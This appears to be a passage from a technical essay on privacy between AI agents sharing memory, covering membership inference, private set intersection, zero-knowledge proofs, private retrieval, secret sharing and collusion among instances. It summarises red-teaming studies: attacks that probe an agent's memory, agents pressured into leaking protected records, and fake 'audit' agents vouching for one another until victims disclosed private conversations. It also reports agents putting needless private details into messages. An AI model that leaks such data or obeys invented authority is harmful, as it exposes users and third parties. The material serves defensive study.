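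Agent memory is harder to test because an agent can often guess one fact from related ones. *MRMMIA* (Chen, Pang and Wang, 2026) addresses this by adding follow-up questions such as "What information in your memory supports this?" An agent that is guessing tends to reveal it in its reply. Without the follow-ups, the attack could not identify any stored items at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent.

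The *false-positive rate* is the share of absent records that an attack wrongly reports as present. At a rate of 1 per cent, with attackers who saw only the answers, the results were:

| Study | Target | Questions per record | Stored records identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naseh and colleagues | Retrieval databases | 30 | 25.9–90.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Retrieval databases | 5 | 30.6–90.6% |
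| Chen and colleagues | Memory of chat agents | 5 | 45.2–91.4% |

The ranges cover different models, datasets and memory systems. A hit is also stronger evidence when B was already likely to have the record, so membership inference is much better for confirming a suspicion than for searching for secrets at random. Suppose an attack identifies 70 per cent of stored records and wrongly flags about 1 per cent of the others. If A already thinks there is an even chance that B has notes on a particular flaw, a hit raises that to about 99 per cent. If A instead goes through 1,000 flaws and B has notes on ten of them, A can expect seven correct hits and about ten false ones.

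These results may not carry over fully to B's assistant. The target models were small (2 to 14 billion parameters), and the attackers had the exact record, whereas A would have to guess what B's notes say. Naseh and colleagues also found that models can often answer questions about a document they haven't seen because they already know the subject. A good answer from B is therefore weak evidence if the workaround is common knowledge, but strong evidence if only companies that run version 3 would know it.

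One possible defence is to detect the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding Privacy of Retrieval Data against Membership Inference Attacks*, look for questions that are unusually close to a single stored document and hide that document from the model. They report success against several attacks. However, Nguyen and colleagues report that this detector wrongly flagged up to 88 per cent of harmless questions in their tests, while a detector based on GPT-4 caught only about 6 per cent of their own attack questions. B would have the same difficulty, since an honest request for help with the hole is also very close to a single lesson.

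### Neither confirm nor deny

B could instead give the same answer whether or not it has notes, such as "I neither confirm nor deny that I know about this". Instructing the assistant to do this isn't enough. When Chen and colleagues told their agent not to "confirm, or deny" details of its stored memories, among other things, the share of stored items identified on one dataset fell only from 72.1 to 68.9 per cent.

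The answer protects B only if B also gives it when it has nothing to hide. Suppose A thinks there is an even chance that B has notes on the hole. B always refuses if it has notes, and refuses with probability q if it doesn't. After a refusal, the chance that B has notes is

1 / (1 + q)

If B refuses only when it knows the thing, q is 0 and A can be certain from a refusal that B knows it. If B also refuses a quarter of the time when it doesn't know it, A can be 80 per cent sure. A stays at 50 per cent only if q is 1, meaning that B always refuses when it doesn't know it.

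To reach q = 1, the companies can build the refusal into the exchange protocol:

1. They agree on one list of topics that no assistant will discuss in direct messages, such as security holes in any version of the library. If B alone refused to discuss version 3, the choice of topic would give it away.
2. A filter outside the model checks each question against the list before the assistant searches its memory. The decision then depends only on the question.
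3. The filter sends a fixed sentence after a fixed delay, so wording and timing don't vary either.

The cost is that A can no longer get B's help with security holes, even when neither company has anything to hide.

### Comparing lists without showing them

A and B may want to check whether they have notes on the same flaw before either says which flaw its notes cover. Suppose a public catalogue lists one million software flaws, and the flaw in version 3 is number 4471.

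A can send a *hash* of the number, but this protects A only if there are too many candidates to try. A hash is a fingerprint that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse. B hashes the numbers of the flaws it has notes on and looks for a match. However, B can also hash every number in the catalogue, which takes a laptop about a second, and see which one gives A's hash.

Small fixes don't solve this. Mixing a random value into the hash doesn't help, because B needs the same value to compare its own numbers. A key shared only by A and B would keep the memory's host from testing candidates, but B could still test them. A deliberately slow hash that takes a tenth of a second would delay B by about 28 hours on a single processor.

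*Private set intersection* is a family of protocols that let two parties find the items they have in common without revealing the rest. *Privacy-Preserving Inconsistency Measurement* (2025) gives a simple version for one number each. It uses encryption that allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers:

1. A encrypts its number x and sends the result to B. Only A has the key to decrypt it.
2. B subtracts its own number y, multiplies the difference by a random non-zero number r, and sends the result back. B does all this without decrypting anything.
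3. A decrypts r(x − y). If the result is 0, the numbers match. Otherwise A knows only that they differ.

Suppose A enters 4471, while B enters 3902 and picks r = 123,456. The difference between their entries, multiplied by r, is 70,246,464. This product could help A guess the difference, which must divide it, so the parties keep only the remainder after dividing by a large prime. With the prime 1,000,003, A sees 246,254. A different r could have produced any other non-zero remainder.

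B can't check every entry in the catalogue against what A sent, the way it did with the hash. Good encryption adds fresh randomness each time, so B's own encryption of 4471 wouldn't match A's. If B has notes on several flaws, it can return one result for each in random order. A can then count the results to learn how many flaws B has notes on, unless B adds dummy results.

### What a correct match gives away

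If B also enters 4471, A gets a 0 and learns that B has notes on a hole in version 3. No protocol can prevent this, because A deduces it from its own number and the agreed result. Such information is called semi-private. Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) write in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that secure computation hides the inputs, "yet permitted outputs still reflect those inputs".

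A can also enter items that it doesn't have. The arithmetic doesn't check whether A has notes on flaw 4471, so A can use the protocol to test any guess about B's list. If the protocol accepts long lists, A can enter the whole catalogue and receive B's complete list as the "common" items.

Some versions of the protocol reveal only how many items match, but this doesn't protect B if A enters a single flaw, because the count is then 0 or 1. B could insist on at least 50 items, but A could add 49 flaws in software that B would never use. B can limit how many items A enters and how often it runs the protocol, but one well-chosen guess is enough to reveal B's software version.

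### Proving possession without showing the content

B could demand proof that A's items are genuine. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a checker that somebody knows a secret without revealing it. Suppose the library's maintainers give a company a secret receipt number when it reports a flaw in its systems. The proof below uses tiny numbers to show B that A has a receipt. It replaces each power of 2 with its remainder after division by 23, and each exponent with its remainder after division by 11.

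1. A's receipt is x = 7. The maintainers have published y = 2⁷, which leaves 13.
2. A picks a random number k = 4 and sends B t = 2⁴ = 16.
3. B replies with a random challenge, e = 3.
4. A sends s = k + e·x = 25, which leaves 3.
5. B checks that 2ˢ equals t·yᵉ. Both leave 8, so B accepts.

B can't work out x from s because it doesn't know k. Somebody without the receipt could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance. With numbers this small, B could find x by trial and error, so real systems use far larger ones.

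If each flaw has its own y, B also learns from the proof which flaw A reported. With a more elaborate proof, A can show that it has a receipt for one of many flaws without revealing which, and can tie that receipt to the number it enters in the intersection protocol. This would stop A from inventing items, but the maintainers would have to keep a record of which companies have which flaws.

A zero-knowledge proof hides the content of what an instance has but reveals that the instance has it, so it is the wrong tool when possession is the secret. It also proves only the exact statement it was built for. For example, A could prove that it has a file with a certain hash, and B still wouldn't know whether the file contains a fix that works.

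### Hiding the question

*Private information retrieval* lets A get the workaround from a shared memory without revealing what it asked for, which none of the methods above does. The simplest form is to download the whole memory and search the copy locally, which is sensible for a few thousand short lessons.

For a larger memory, A can use two hosts that hold identical copies and don't compare notes. Suppose there are eight lessons and A wants lesson 5:

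1. A picks a random selection of lessons, say 2, 5 and 7, and sends it to one host.
2. It sends the other host the same selection with lesson 5 switched, so it asks for 2 and 7. If lesson 5 had not been in the selection, A would have added it.
3. Each host combines its lessons bit by bit, in such a way that combining the same lesson twice cancels it out, and returns the result.
4. A combines the two results. Lessons 2 and 7 cancel out, and lesson 5 remains.

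Each host sees a random selection that is as likely to include lesson 5 as not. If the two hosts compare requests, though, they can see that lesson 5 is the only difference. With a million lessons, each request takes about 125 kilobytes, and each host has to read about half the memory to answer. *Multi-Agent Distributed Optimization With Feasible Set Privacy* (2025) uses the same kind of masking to find common items, sending a random list of numbers to one database and a slightly altered copy to the others.

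### A's question about version 3

For the hole in version 3, A's options come out like this:

| How A asks | What B learns about A | What A learns about B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | A is interested in flaw 4471 | Whether B has notes, and perhaps the workaround |
| Plain question, and every company refuses such questions | A is interested in flaw 4471 | Nothing |
| Hashed number | A is interested in flaw 4471 | Whether B has notes |
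| Private set intersection | A is comparing flaws, but not which | Whether B has notes |
| Private retrieval from the shared memory | Nothing | The workaround, and its author if the lesson is signed |

Private retrieval is the best option for A, but it requires B to have posted the lesson. Leaving out B's name gives little protection, because A knows it didn't write the lesson, so either B or C must have.

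B could send the workaround to the library's maintainers instead and ask them to include it in their upgrade notes. Everyone expects the maintainers to know about version 3, so their having a workaround reveals nothing about B. A could then download the notes for every version. B would have to trust the maintainers with the knowledge that it probably still runs version 3.

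## Trusted peers that infer too much

The maintainers would know things about B even if they never misused that knowledge, and any honest company that receives a message would likewise know things about the sender. When A sends B a lesson, B's assistant reads it to keep B's shop running. It may also work out why A needed the fix, even though B follows every rule of the exchange.

### What makes a peer merely curious

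In cryptography, a curious peer is called semi-honest. As Lindell (2017) defines it in *How To Simulate It*, a tutorial on security proofs, a semi-honest peer follows the protocol exactly and uses its true input, but may study the messages it received and its own internal state, and nothing else. Lindell considers this a very weak adversary. A party that departs from the protocol even slightly, for example by choosing its random numbers in a non-random way, can break some protocols completely. Protection against a semi-honest party still rules out accidental leaks, which may be enough for parties that basically trust each other and only want to be sure that no record of their data ends up elsewhere.

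By this definition, A is a curious peer when it compares its real list of software flaws with B's, but not if it adds a flaw it has no notes on just to test B.

Free text makes this distinction less clear because few exchange protocols would limit what a peer may ask. A's assistant could word a question to draw out B's version without breaking any rule. The operators should therefore write a limit into the protocol, such as "ask only what your own work requires", because following a protocol without one hardly restricts a peer.

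### Reproducing what the peer saw

A definition of security has to allow for a peer that already knows something about the secret. Lindell's definition does this by comparing two situations. In the first, the peer takes part in the protocol and sees its own input, its random numbers and every message it receives. Together these are its view. In the second, a program called a *simulator* has only the peer's input and intended output. The protocol is secure if the simulator can produce a fake view that no efficient program can tell from the real one. The peer then learns from the messages only what it could have worked out from its own input and output.

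Suppose A, B and C want to know how many hours they lost to faults in the library last month, without revealing their individual figures. A lost 40 hours, B lost 12 and C lost 5:

1. A picks a random number between 0 and 999, say 731, adds its 40 and sends 771 to B.
2. B adds 12 and sends 783 to C.
3. C adds 5 and sends 788 to A.
4. A subtracts 731 and tells the others the total, 57.

If a sum passes 999, the companies drop the thousands. B's view is its own figure of 12, the message 771 and the total 57. Whatever A's figure was, B was equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 999, so the simulator can replace 771 with a number picked at random. The protocol passes the test for B, and similar arguments work for A and C.

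But B can still subtract its own 12 hours from 57 and learn that A and C lost 45 hours between them. If B knows that C is a small contractor that rarely uses the library, it can guess that A lost nearly all of those hours, and wonder what A is doing that makes the library fail so often. The test permits this because the companies agreed to reveal the total.

The simulation test permits much more disclosure with lessons. B is supposed to receive the lesson itself, so a simulator can reproduce B's view by copying it, and the exchange passes the test however much the lesson reveals. The test is useful for calculations like this sum or a private set intersection, but with lessons the risk is what B can infer from the text.

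### What a routine message gives away

Language models are good at working out what a text implies. According to *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026), *Beyond Memorization* (Robin Staab and colleagues, 2023) showed that models can infer a writer's age, location and occupation from indirect clues. More recent work has tested whether assistants leave such clues in the messages they write for their users.

In *InferPriv*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave assistants a memory of ordinary facts about an invented user, plus three records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy or financial distress. The assistant then answered a routine request, such as a hotel booking, that didn't require those records. A second model, playing the honest but curious recipient, saw only the request and the reply and made three guesses at sensitive attributes. To allow for lucky guesses,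 Huang and colleagues subtracted the second model's success rate when the assistant's memory held no sensitive records.

| Model | Named the attribute, without → with a privacy instruction | Recipient could infer it, without → with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% → 0.0% | 40.8% → 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% → 0.9% | 26.1% → 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% → 0.0% | 19.4% → 16.3% |
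| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% → 2.9% | 55.7% → 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% → 14.7% | 61.3% → 37.4% |

The instruction removed most of the telltale words but left many of the clues. In one reply, the assistant didn't mention diabetes but asked for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies. It could have asked whether the room had a fridge without giving the reason. The instruction lowered task completion by at most 2.3 percentage points.

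These rates overstate how often a single message reveals an attribute, because a case counted as a leak if any of five replies revealed it. Travel plans also reveal more about a person than a lesson about a database library does. But A's load figure could similarly stay in the message even if A were told to keep the takeover secret.

A model may also be able to work out who wrote a text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) removed the names and links from the profiles of 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. An AI agent with web search then identified 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for $1 to $4 per profile. A skilled investigator could have used the same clues, but the search might have taken hours.

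These users had never tried to hide, so people who do should be harder to find. In a more realistic test, the agent worked from partly redacted interviews with 33 scientists. It suggested names for 11 of them, and Lermen and colleagues judged nine to be correct, although they couldn't fully verify this.

This matters to the engineer at B who took the shop offline. If B shares her account of the outage, a future employer's AI agent could compare it with her posts on public forums. Rewriting the account may help. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that identifies who wrote a news article from measurements of its style. Rewriting articles with guidance from the agent's own reasoning made their writers harder to identify and preserved the meaning.

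### Senders that say too much

A curious peer can only make inferences from what it receives, but assistants often send more than the task needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) tested three models on 20 everyday tasks that involved calling an outside service. When a user wanted to ask a manager for a day off, all three models put "severe anxiety and panic attacks since the layoffs" in the e-mail.

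Between 81 and 88 per cent of the calls contained private data that the service didn't need. An instruction to minimise private data, with examples, reduced this to 36 per cent for GPT-4o and 50 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B. The models are old and there were few tasks. Searches about addiction, child custody and bankruptcy leaked private data regardless of the instructions, probably because the private matter was the subject of the search. B has the same problem when it asks about version 3.

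Withholding information is harder when the other side needs some of it. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) studied this in *MAGPIE* using 200 simulated negotiations, each with three to seven agents, over matters such as budgets and university admissions. Each agent had its own goals, some facts it could share and some private facts that affected what it could accept. The agents exchanged messages and proposals for up to ten rounds and succeeded only if they all accepted the same proposal. GPT-5 then read the conversation and judged whether each private fact could be inferred from it, in full or in part.

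In the *implicit* condition, agents had to work out which facts were private. In the *explicit* condition, their instructions listed the private facts and the penalties for revealing them.

| Model | Private facts leaked, implicit | Private facts leaked, explicit | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 10.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 4.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 7.0 |
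| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 5.4 |

The abstract gives 35.1 per cent as GPT-5's rate under explicit instructions, but the detailed results show that this is the implicit rate.

The difference is surprisingly small, given that the instruction names the exact facts to protect. Most of the leaks were hints that didn't state the protected fact, such as an agent with a hidden financial motive remarking that the project "would really help my financial and career trajectory". Some leakage was hard to avoid, because the private facts shaped what each agent could accept. The agents gained little from their openness, since even the most successful model reached agreement in only 13.5 per cent of negotiations.

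All five models are more than a year old. Huang and colleagues' results are a better guide to current models, although their task, booking a hotel, is easier than negotiating.

Agents may also share more when others do. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) ran a simulated social network in which 2,533 agents posted in 124 communities for 25 simulated days. Each agent had a detailed private profile of an invented person, and the agents used GPT-5 and two smaller versions of it. Of about 111,000 posts and replies, roughly 2,500 revealed something private. Replies did so 12.8 per cent of the time when the message before them had, and 1.6 per cent of the time when it had not.

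This eightfold difference doesn't prove that the agents copied each other, because a thread that invites introductions will attract personal details from everyone. The rate was over 16 per cent in the community for introductions and under 2 per cent in the communities about memory and agent tools. The exchange between A, B and C is more like those in the technical communities. Priyanshu and colleagues also treat their rates as upper bounds, because a language model decided what counted as a leak.

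In a second experiment, the researchers put single agents into a frozen copy of the network, usually after adding posts that made disclosure look normal. A privacy instruction cut the number of messages that leaked information from 2,296 to 482 for GPT-5, but only from 2,624 to 2,102 for GPT-4o.

### From 1 per cent to 17

The harm a hint does depends on how far it moves the observer's belief. The *prior* is the probability the observer gave the private fact before the message, and the *posterior* is the probability afterwards.

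Suppose B thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that A is building a product that pays people's wages every day instead of once a month. A's assistant then asks how to keep the library recording payments around the clock. Suppose a payroll firm has a 20 per cent chance of asking this if it is building such a product, and a 1 per cent chance if it isn't. The question is then 20 times more likely if B's suspicion is right.

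Imagine 10,000 payroll firms like A. A hundred of them are building the product, and 20 of those ask the question. Of the other 9,900 firms, 99 ask it. So 119 firms ask, and 20 of them are building the product, which is about 17 per cent. The same calculation in odds is

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = (1/99) × 20 = 20/99

and odds of 20 to 99 are a probability of 20/119.

The posterior depends on the observer's prior as well as the question's likelihood ratio of 20. An observer who started at 0.1 per cent would end at about 2 per cent, and one who started at 30 per cent would end at about 90 per cent. An observer who started at 1 per cent would be at 17 per cent before hearing a second revealing question.

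This calculation also shows a weakness in the limit from the first section, TV(P₀, P₁) ≤ ε, which caps how much the probability of any event may depend on the private fact. With probabilities of 20 and 1 per cent, the gap is 0.19, so a strict limit would rule the question out. But if A would ask with a probability of 2 per cent when building the product and 0.1 per cent otherwise, the gap is only 0.019, which fits within a limit of 0.02 if nothing else in B's view differs. B's estimate still jumps from 1 to 17 per cent when A asks. A small ε makes such jumps rare but doesn't limit their size. If the designers instead limited the likelihood ratio to 2, no single message could raise B's estimate from 1 per cent to more than about 2.

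Savaux and colleagues describe an older measure, *Valuations of Possible States*, in which an agent loses privacy to the extent that others can narrow down the states it might be in. This works well for B's version number. If B could be running any of five versions and its question rules out four, the loss is obvious. But after A's question about payments, B still considers it possible that A is building the product and possible that it isn't, so a simple count of the remaining states would not show the rise from 1 to 17 per cent.

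### When a guess becomes a stored fact

B's assistant might treat a 17 per cent probability as certainty and write "A is building a daily-pay product" in its memory. An instance that starts next month would read the note without seeing the question that led to it, and would have no reason to doubt it.

Some agent designs make it easy for agents to mistake their guesses for facts. In the simulation by Juneja and colleagues, agents could store what they inferred about the others' motives alongside what they had observed. They could look back at only the last two rounds of conversation, so they could still have a note after losing access to the evidence for it. The design doesn't show how often agents make this mistake.

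The note can then reach others without anyone intending to share it. Li and Xu warn that agents typically hand over a conversation's full context when they delegate a task, even if the other agent needs only a small part of it. B's assistant could therefore send its guess about A to the testing firm along with the next upgrade test.

### Rules that A can't check

A could ask B to accept rules on what it does with A's messages. An honest peer will try to follow them, but it can still break them by accident:

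| Rule for B | What it helps to prevent | How B could break it by accident | What A can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete A's lessons after 30 days | B combines a lesson with something it learns later | A backup or a memory note survives | B's records, if B allows an audit |
| Use the lessons only to maintain the library | B acts on a guess about A's plans | The guess sits in a memory that B's sales assistant also reads | Very little |
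| Pass the lessons to nobody else | The testing firm reads them | B's assistant attaches a lesson to a task it delegates | Whether a specially worded copy turns up elsewhere |

The retention rule has to cover both the lesson and any notes that B's assistant derived from it. Otherwise B can delete A's question on time and keep the conclusion for years. Similarly, A can trace a copied lesson by giving each peer slightly different wording, but it can't trace a conclusion that somebody has reworded.

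Software could make these rules easier to keep. Li and Xu point out that protocols such as the Model Context Protocol carry no information about privacy, and propose adding privacy labels and a way to negotiate how long the recipient may keep data. A lesson could then arrive with a deletion date, which B's system would apply automatically. This would be more reliable than telling B's assistant to remember the date, because models follow privacy instructions inconsistently. A would still have to trust B to run the software and to delete the lesson from its backups.

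The rules are useful among companies that trust each other, because many leaks come from oversight, as B's did with the testing firm. A deletion date also helps with a secret like the takeover, since the testing firm can't combine the load figure with next month's news if it has already deleted the figure. But the rules can't undo an inference that B has already made, so the operators should keep permanent secrets out of the message.

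### When the inference is wrong

At 17 per cent, B's suspicion about A is wrong roughly five times out of six. A wrong inference may do as much harm as a correct one, depending on how the harm comes about.

Some harms occur only if the inferred fact is true. If an attacker wrongly concludes that B runs version 3, an attack through that version's published vulnerability fails. B may receive some unwelcome traffic, but it loses far less than if the guess were right.

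Other harm requires only that somebody believes the inference and acts on it, whether or not it is true. If a prospective employer's agent names the wrong engineer as the cause of B's outage, she loses the job just as the right one would have. She may never have worked for B, and she won't know there is a mistake to correct. About one in ten of the names that Lermen and colleagues' agent gave for Hacker News users was wrong. Harm can also follow when a manager wrongly infers that an applicant is pregnant, or when investors bid up the price of A's rival because they expect a takeover that A never planned.

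A threat model can easily miss these cases, because a requirement that an observer "must not learn" a fact doesn't cover false conclusions. Huang and colleagues' leakage rate also counts only correct guesses. Where a belief can hurt someone even if it is false, the list of protected interests should also specify which false conclusions the exchange must not encourage.

Correcting a false conclusion can cause other problems. If A denies a rumour about a product it isn't building, its silence about the next rumour will look like confirmation. It is safer for B's assistant to record its uncertainty from the start. If it has to keep a note about A, "asked once about round-the-clock payments" is accurate and shows the next instance how little evidence there is.

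## Colluding instances

B learns little about A from a note such as "asked once about round-the-clock payments", but may learn more by comparing it with a note that C has. Instances *collude* when they pool what they have received or coordinate what they ask. A sender can protect itself against pooling only by limiting what the whole group receives. If peers work together to persuade one instance to disclose a secret, the defence has to be at that instance.

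A and C can work out B's version number by pooling what they learn from its questions. Suppose companies use versions 2, 3 and 4 of the library. B asks A how to replace a setting that version 4 removed, which suggests that B runs version 2 or 3. It asks C about a fault that first appeared in version 3 and is still there in version 4, which suggests version 3 or 4. Neither peer can identify the version alone, but together they can tell that it is version 3. This is compositional leakage, and B can't detect it, because A and C share what they learned after B's part is over. An attempt at persuasion, by contrast, leaves messages in B's log.

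B's two questions would also end up in one place, without any collusion, if A bought C or if both stored their notes with the same supplier.

### Putting the answers together

In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested how well agents prevent this. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents, the defenders, each held one harmless-looking table. In their illustration, one table matches customer numbers to names, another lists purchases and a third covers insurance claims. Someone with entries from all three could work out that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, so he may be worried about his heart. Other combinations led to harmless conclusions, which the defenders were supposed to allow.

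One attacker questioned the defenders in turn, and each defender could answer or refuse. Colluding instances would get the same information as that attacker if they each questioned one defender and then compared answers.

When defenders used plain step-by-step reasoning, the attacker failed completely in only 31.1 per cent of sensitive cases against Qwen3-32B and 34.1 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The abstract's figure of about 39 per cent is for Gemini defenders that also had a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions. GPT-5 defenders did much better, at 70.5 per cent.

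Even the low figures may make the two weaker models look better than they are. Harmless combinations also failed in 31.1 per cent of cases with Qwen and 34.1 per cent with Gemini, as expected if the defenders couldn't tell the two kinds of question apart.

Patil and colleagues then tried two main defences. In the *theory-of-mind* defence, each defender estimates what the questioner already knows and refuses if its answer would complete a sensitive combination. In the *collaborative* defence, the defenders share the questions they have received and their answers, then vote on each new question, and a single vote to refuse blocks the answer. For comparison, they also had one defender vote several times without any shared history.

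| Defence | Sensitive combinations stopped (Qwen / Gemini / GPT-5) | Harmless combinations completed (Qwen / Gemini / GPT-5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1 / 34.1 / 70.5% | 68.9 / 65.9 / 63.6% |
| Theory of mind | 88.8 / 96.6 / 94.2% | 57.1 / 52.9 / 61.6% |
| Collaborative | 86.5 / 89.9 / 88.0% | 70.2 / 69.7 / 66.3% |
| One defender voting alone | 97.1 / 92.7 / 81.1% | 57.4 / 61.0 / 65.6% |

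The theory-of-mind defence stopped most attacks but also blocked more legitimate work, especially with Gemini. The collaborative defence stopped slightly fewer attacks without reducing legitimate work. When Patil and colleagues paired each sensitive case with a harmless one, the best combination of model and defence handled both correctly in only 61.8 per cent of pairs.

Patil and colleagues gave the attacker a correct plan for each scenario, which a real attacker might lack. The leakage therefore approximates an upper bound on what better planning alone could achieve. However, the attacker ran on Qwen3-32B, and a stronger model might be better at getting the answers and combining them.

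The defenders had advantages too. Under both defences they had a list of the sensitive combinations, whereas A thought of combining its load figure with its rival's size only after hearing about the testing firm. The same attacker also asked every question. If B asked one question and C asked the next, a defender might see nothing suspicious in either.

The collaborative defence has a further problem for companies with secrets from each other, because sharing histories is itself a new exchange. Suppose A wants to stop B from learning both its load figure, which A's assistant has, and the fact that it is adding access logging, which C's assistant knows. A and C would have to show each other everything B has asked them, and would then have both of the questions that reveal B's version. A defender voting alone did almost as well without this exchange. On the average of the two rates in the table,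 it matched the collaborative defence on Qwen and was three to four percentage points behind on the other models.

The operators can instead plan for pooling before they send anything, by naming a group as the observer in the threat model. The group's view is everything its members receive. For A's takeover plan, the possible members are B, C, the memory's host and the testing firm, which makes 15 possible groups. A doesn't need to test all 15. When a member joins, the group still has everything it received before, so the distance TV(P₀, P₁) can't shrink, and a limit that holds for all four together holds for every smaller group. But this is the strictest limit and may rule out lessons that B or C could safely receive alone, so A has to decide the largest group it wants to protect against.

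### One attacker or four

The best available comparison found no advantage for coordinated persuasion over a single attacker. *SwarmLeak* (Farajidizaji, Raina and colleagues, 2026) uses 24 scenarios in which agents from healthcare, law, finance or software engineering work in a group chat. One agent, the victim, can look up a record with five protected fields, such as a patient's name and date of birth. Its instructions allow it to discuss the task but forbid it to post those fields.

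Half the runs had one attacker posing as a colleague, and the other half had four, with a private channel for planning and an additional agent that chose who spoke next. Both sides had 200,000 tokens per run, and the group's planning counted toward the same budget. The attackers all ran on GLM 5.2 and used seven approaches, such as time pressure or offering to share their own record first. Each run ended when the victim first posted a protected field or the budget ran out.

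| Victim's model | Runs with a leak, one attacker / four | Share of protected fields exposed, one attacker / four |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 99.4 / 98.2% | 85.4 / 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.8 / 95.2% | 91.9 / 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 58.9 / 44.6% | 37.7 / 24.6% |
| GLM 5.2 | 0.6 / 0% | 0.1 / 0% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% |

The single attacker did at least as well as the colluding instances against every victim. The victim's model had a far larger effect than collusion, with leak rates ranging from 0 to 99.4 per cent across models.

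As with leaked tokens, a low success rate per attempt can still make a leak likely over many attempts. With a 0.6 per cent chance per independent attempt, 300 attempts would succeed at least once about 84 per cent of the time. The victims also looked up protected data more often than they posted it. GLM 5.2 looked it up in 64.3 per cent of the single-attacker runs. Once the data is in an agent's context, one careless reply can disclose it.

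The equal budget limits what this comparison can show. Each time an attacker reread the conversation, the text counted against the budget again, so the group had fewer tokens left for talking to the victim. The result suggests that coordination wasn't worth the tokens it used, but four companies with separate budgets might do better than one. Farajidizaji and colleagues also tested only one attacking model and one way of organising the group.

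They also forbade the attackers from inventing emergencies or claiming authority that their roles didn't give them. A group might gain most from such lies, because its members can vouch for each other. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes a test of this on an internal platform with over 100 agents. An attacker registered three agents with official-sounding names. Each contacted the victims about the same invented audit and said the other two could confirm it. Many victims complied. One named five agents it had exchanged private messages with, summarised each conversation, and gave dates and message counts. Others refused, including one that remarked that several agents making the same claim didn't prove their authority.

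Microsoft Research didn't run the same attack with a single identity, so the test doesn't measure how much the other two added. It does suggest that extra identities may help when B's assistant has a rule to confirm unusual requests with another peer, because they can back up a story that a lone attacker would have no one to confirm.

The results on pooling and persuasion are compatible because the secret is distributed differently in each case. In the scenarios by Patil and colleagues, no defender has the whole secret, so each additional answer gives the attacker something new. In SwarmLeak, one victim has access to the whole record, and the other three attackers have no part of it to contribute, so they can only repeat or rephrase the request. A, B and C can use the same distinction to judge a group of peers. The number of peers matters a great deal if each would hold a different clue.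 If they would all press B's assistant for the same password, B should worry more about its model and about whether the assistant can read the password at all.

### How many must collude

For calculations and stored keys, designers can set in advance a *collusion threshold*, the number of participants that must pool what they have to learn a secret.

Exposing one company's figure can take fewer colluders than it seems. When A, B and C added up their lost hours, any two could have found the third's figure by subtracting their own from the total. With ten companies, this method would take nine colluders. But if the ten pass a running total around in a ring, as the three did, B's two neighbours are enough. One knows the number it sent to B, the other knows the number it received from B, and the difference is B's figure.

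*Secret sharing* lets the designers choose the threshold. Suppose ten companies join the exchange and keep an encrypted record of who wrote each lesson, to be opened only in a dispute. They want any three companies to be able to open it together, but no two. With a tiny key, the procedure goes like this:

1. The key is 7. The program that creates it picks two random numbers, say 4 and 2, and forms the curve 7 + 4x + 2x².
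2. Company 1 receives the value of the curve at x = 1, company 2 the value at x = 2, and so on, each as a remainder after division by 11. These values are the *shares*. The first three are 2, 1 and 4. The program then deletes the key.
3. Any three shares determine the curve and so the key. For the first three companies the formula is 3 × 2 − 3 × 1 + 4 = 7.
4. Companies 1 and 2 alone can work out only that the key is 3 plus the third share. That share could be anything from 0 to 10, so every possible key is still equally likely.

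Two colluding companies therefore learn nothing at all, however much computing power they have.

*A Privacy Preserving Collusion Secure DCOP Algorithm* (Tassa, Grinshpoun and Yanai, 2019) uses a simpler kind of share to protect a whole calculation. Its agents solve problems like those of Léauté and Faltings, such as dividing up the weeks on a test server, except that each clash has a cost and the agents want the plan with the lowest total cost. If a clash between two agents costs 12, one of them might hold 731 and the other 281. These add up to 1012, and dropping the thousands leaves 12, but either number alone is random. The cost of the best plan found so far also exists only as shares, one per agent. To compare it with the cost of a new plan, the agents run a joint encrypted calculation that returns only whether the new plan costs less.

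A colluding group of fewer than half the agents then learns nothing about the constraints between outsiders or about their choices. An earlier private version of the same algorithm could fail if just two agents shared information. The new version assumes that colluders otherwise follow the protocol, and Tassa and colleagues accept that it may reveal a little about which agents share constraints.

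For A, B and C, however, "fewer than half" means one company, so the algorithm wouldn't protect any of them from the other two. They would need at least five participants to be protected from two that collude. The protection also slows the algorithm down. In tests with seven agents, protecting against curious agents that work alone made it about 100 times slower, and protecting against collusion made it about 100 times slower again. Some of this work can be done in advance, and the delay may be acceptable for booking a server. However, shares can't protect a lesson that its recipients have to read.

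### Counting operators

A threshold of three sounds safe with ten holders. Suppose each holder is corrupt with a probability of 5 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that at least three are corrupt, and can open the record, is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ − 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ − 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 per cent. Now suppose that the ten holders are instances run by only two operators, with five each. A corrupt operator controls all five of its shares, which is more than enough. The chance that at least one of the two is corrupt is 1 − 0.95², or about 9.8 per cent.

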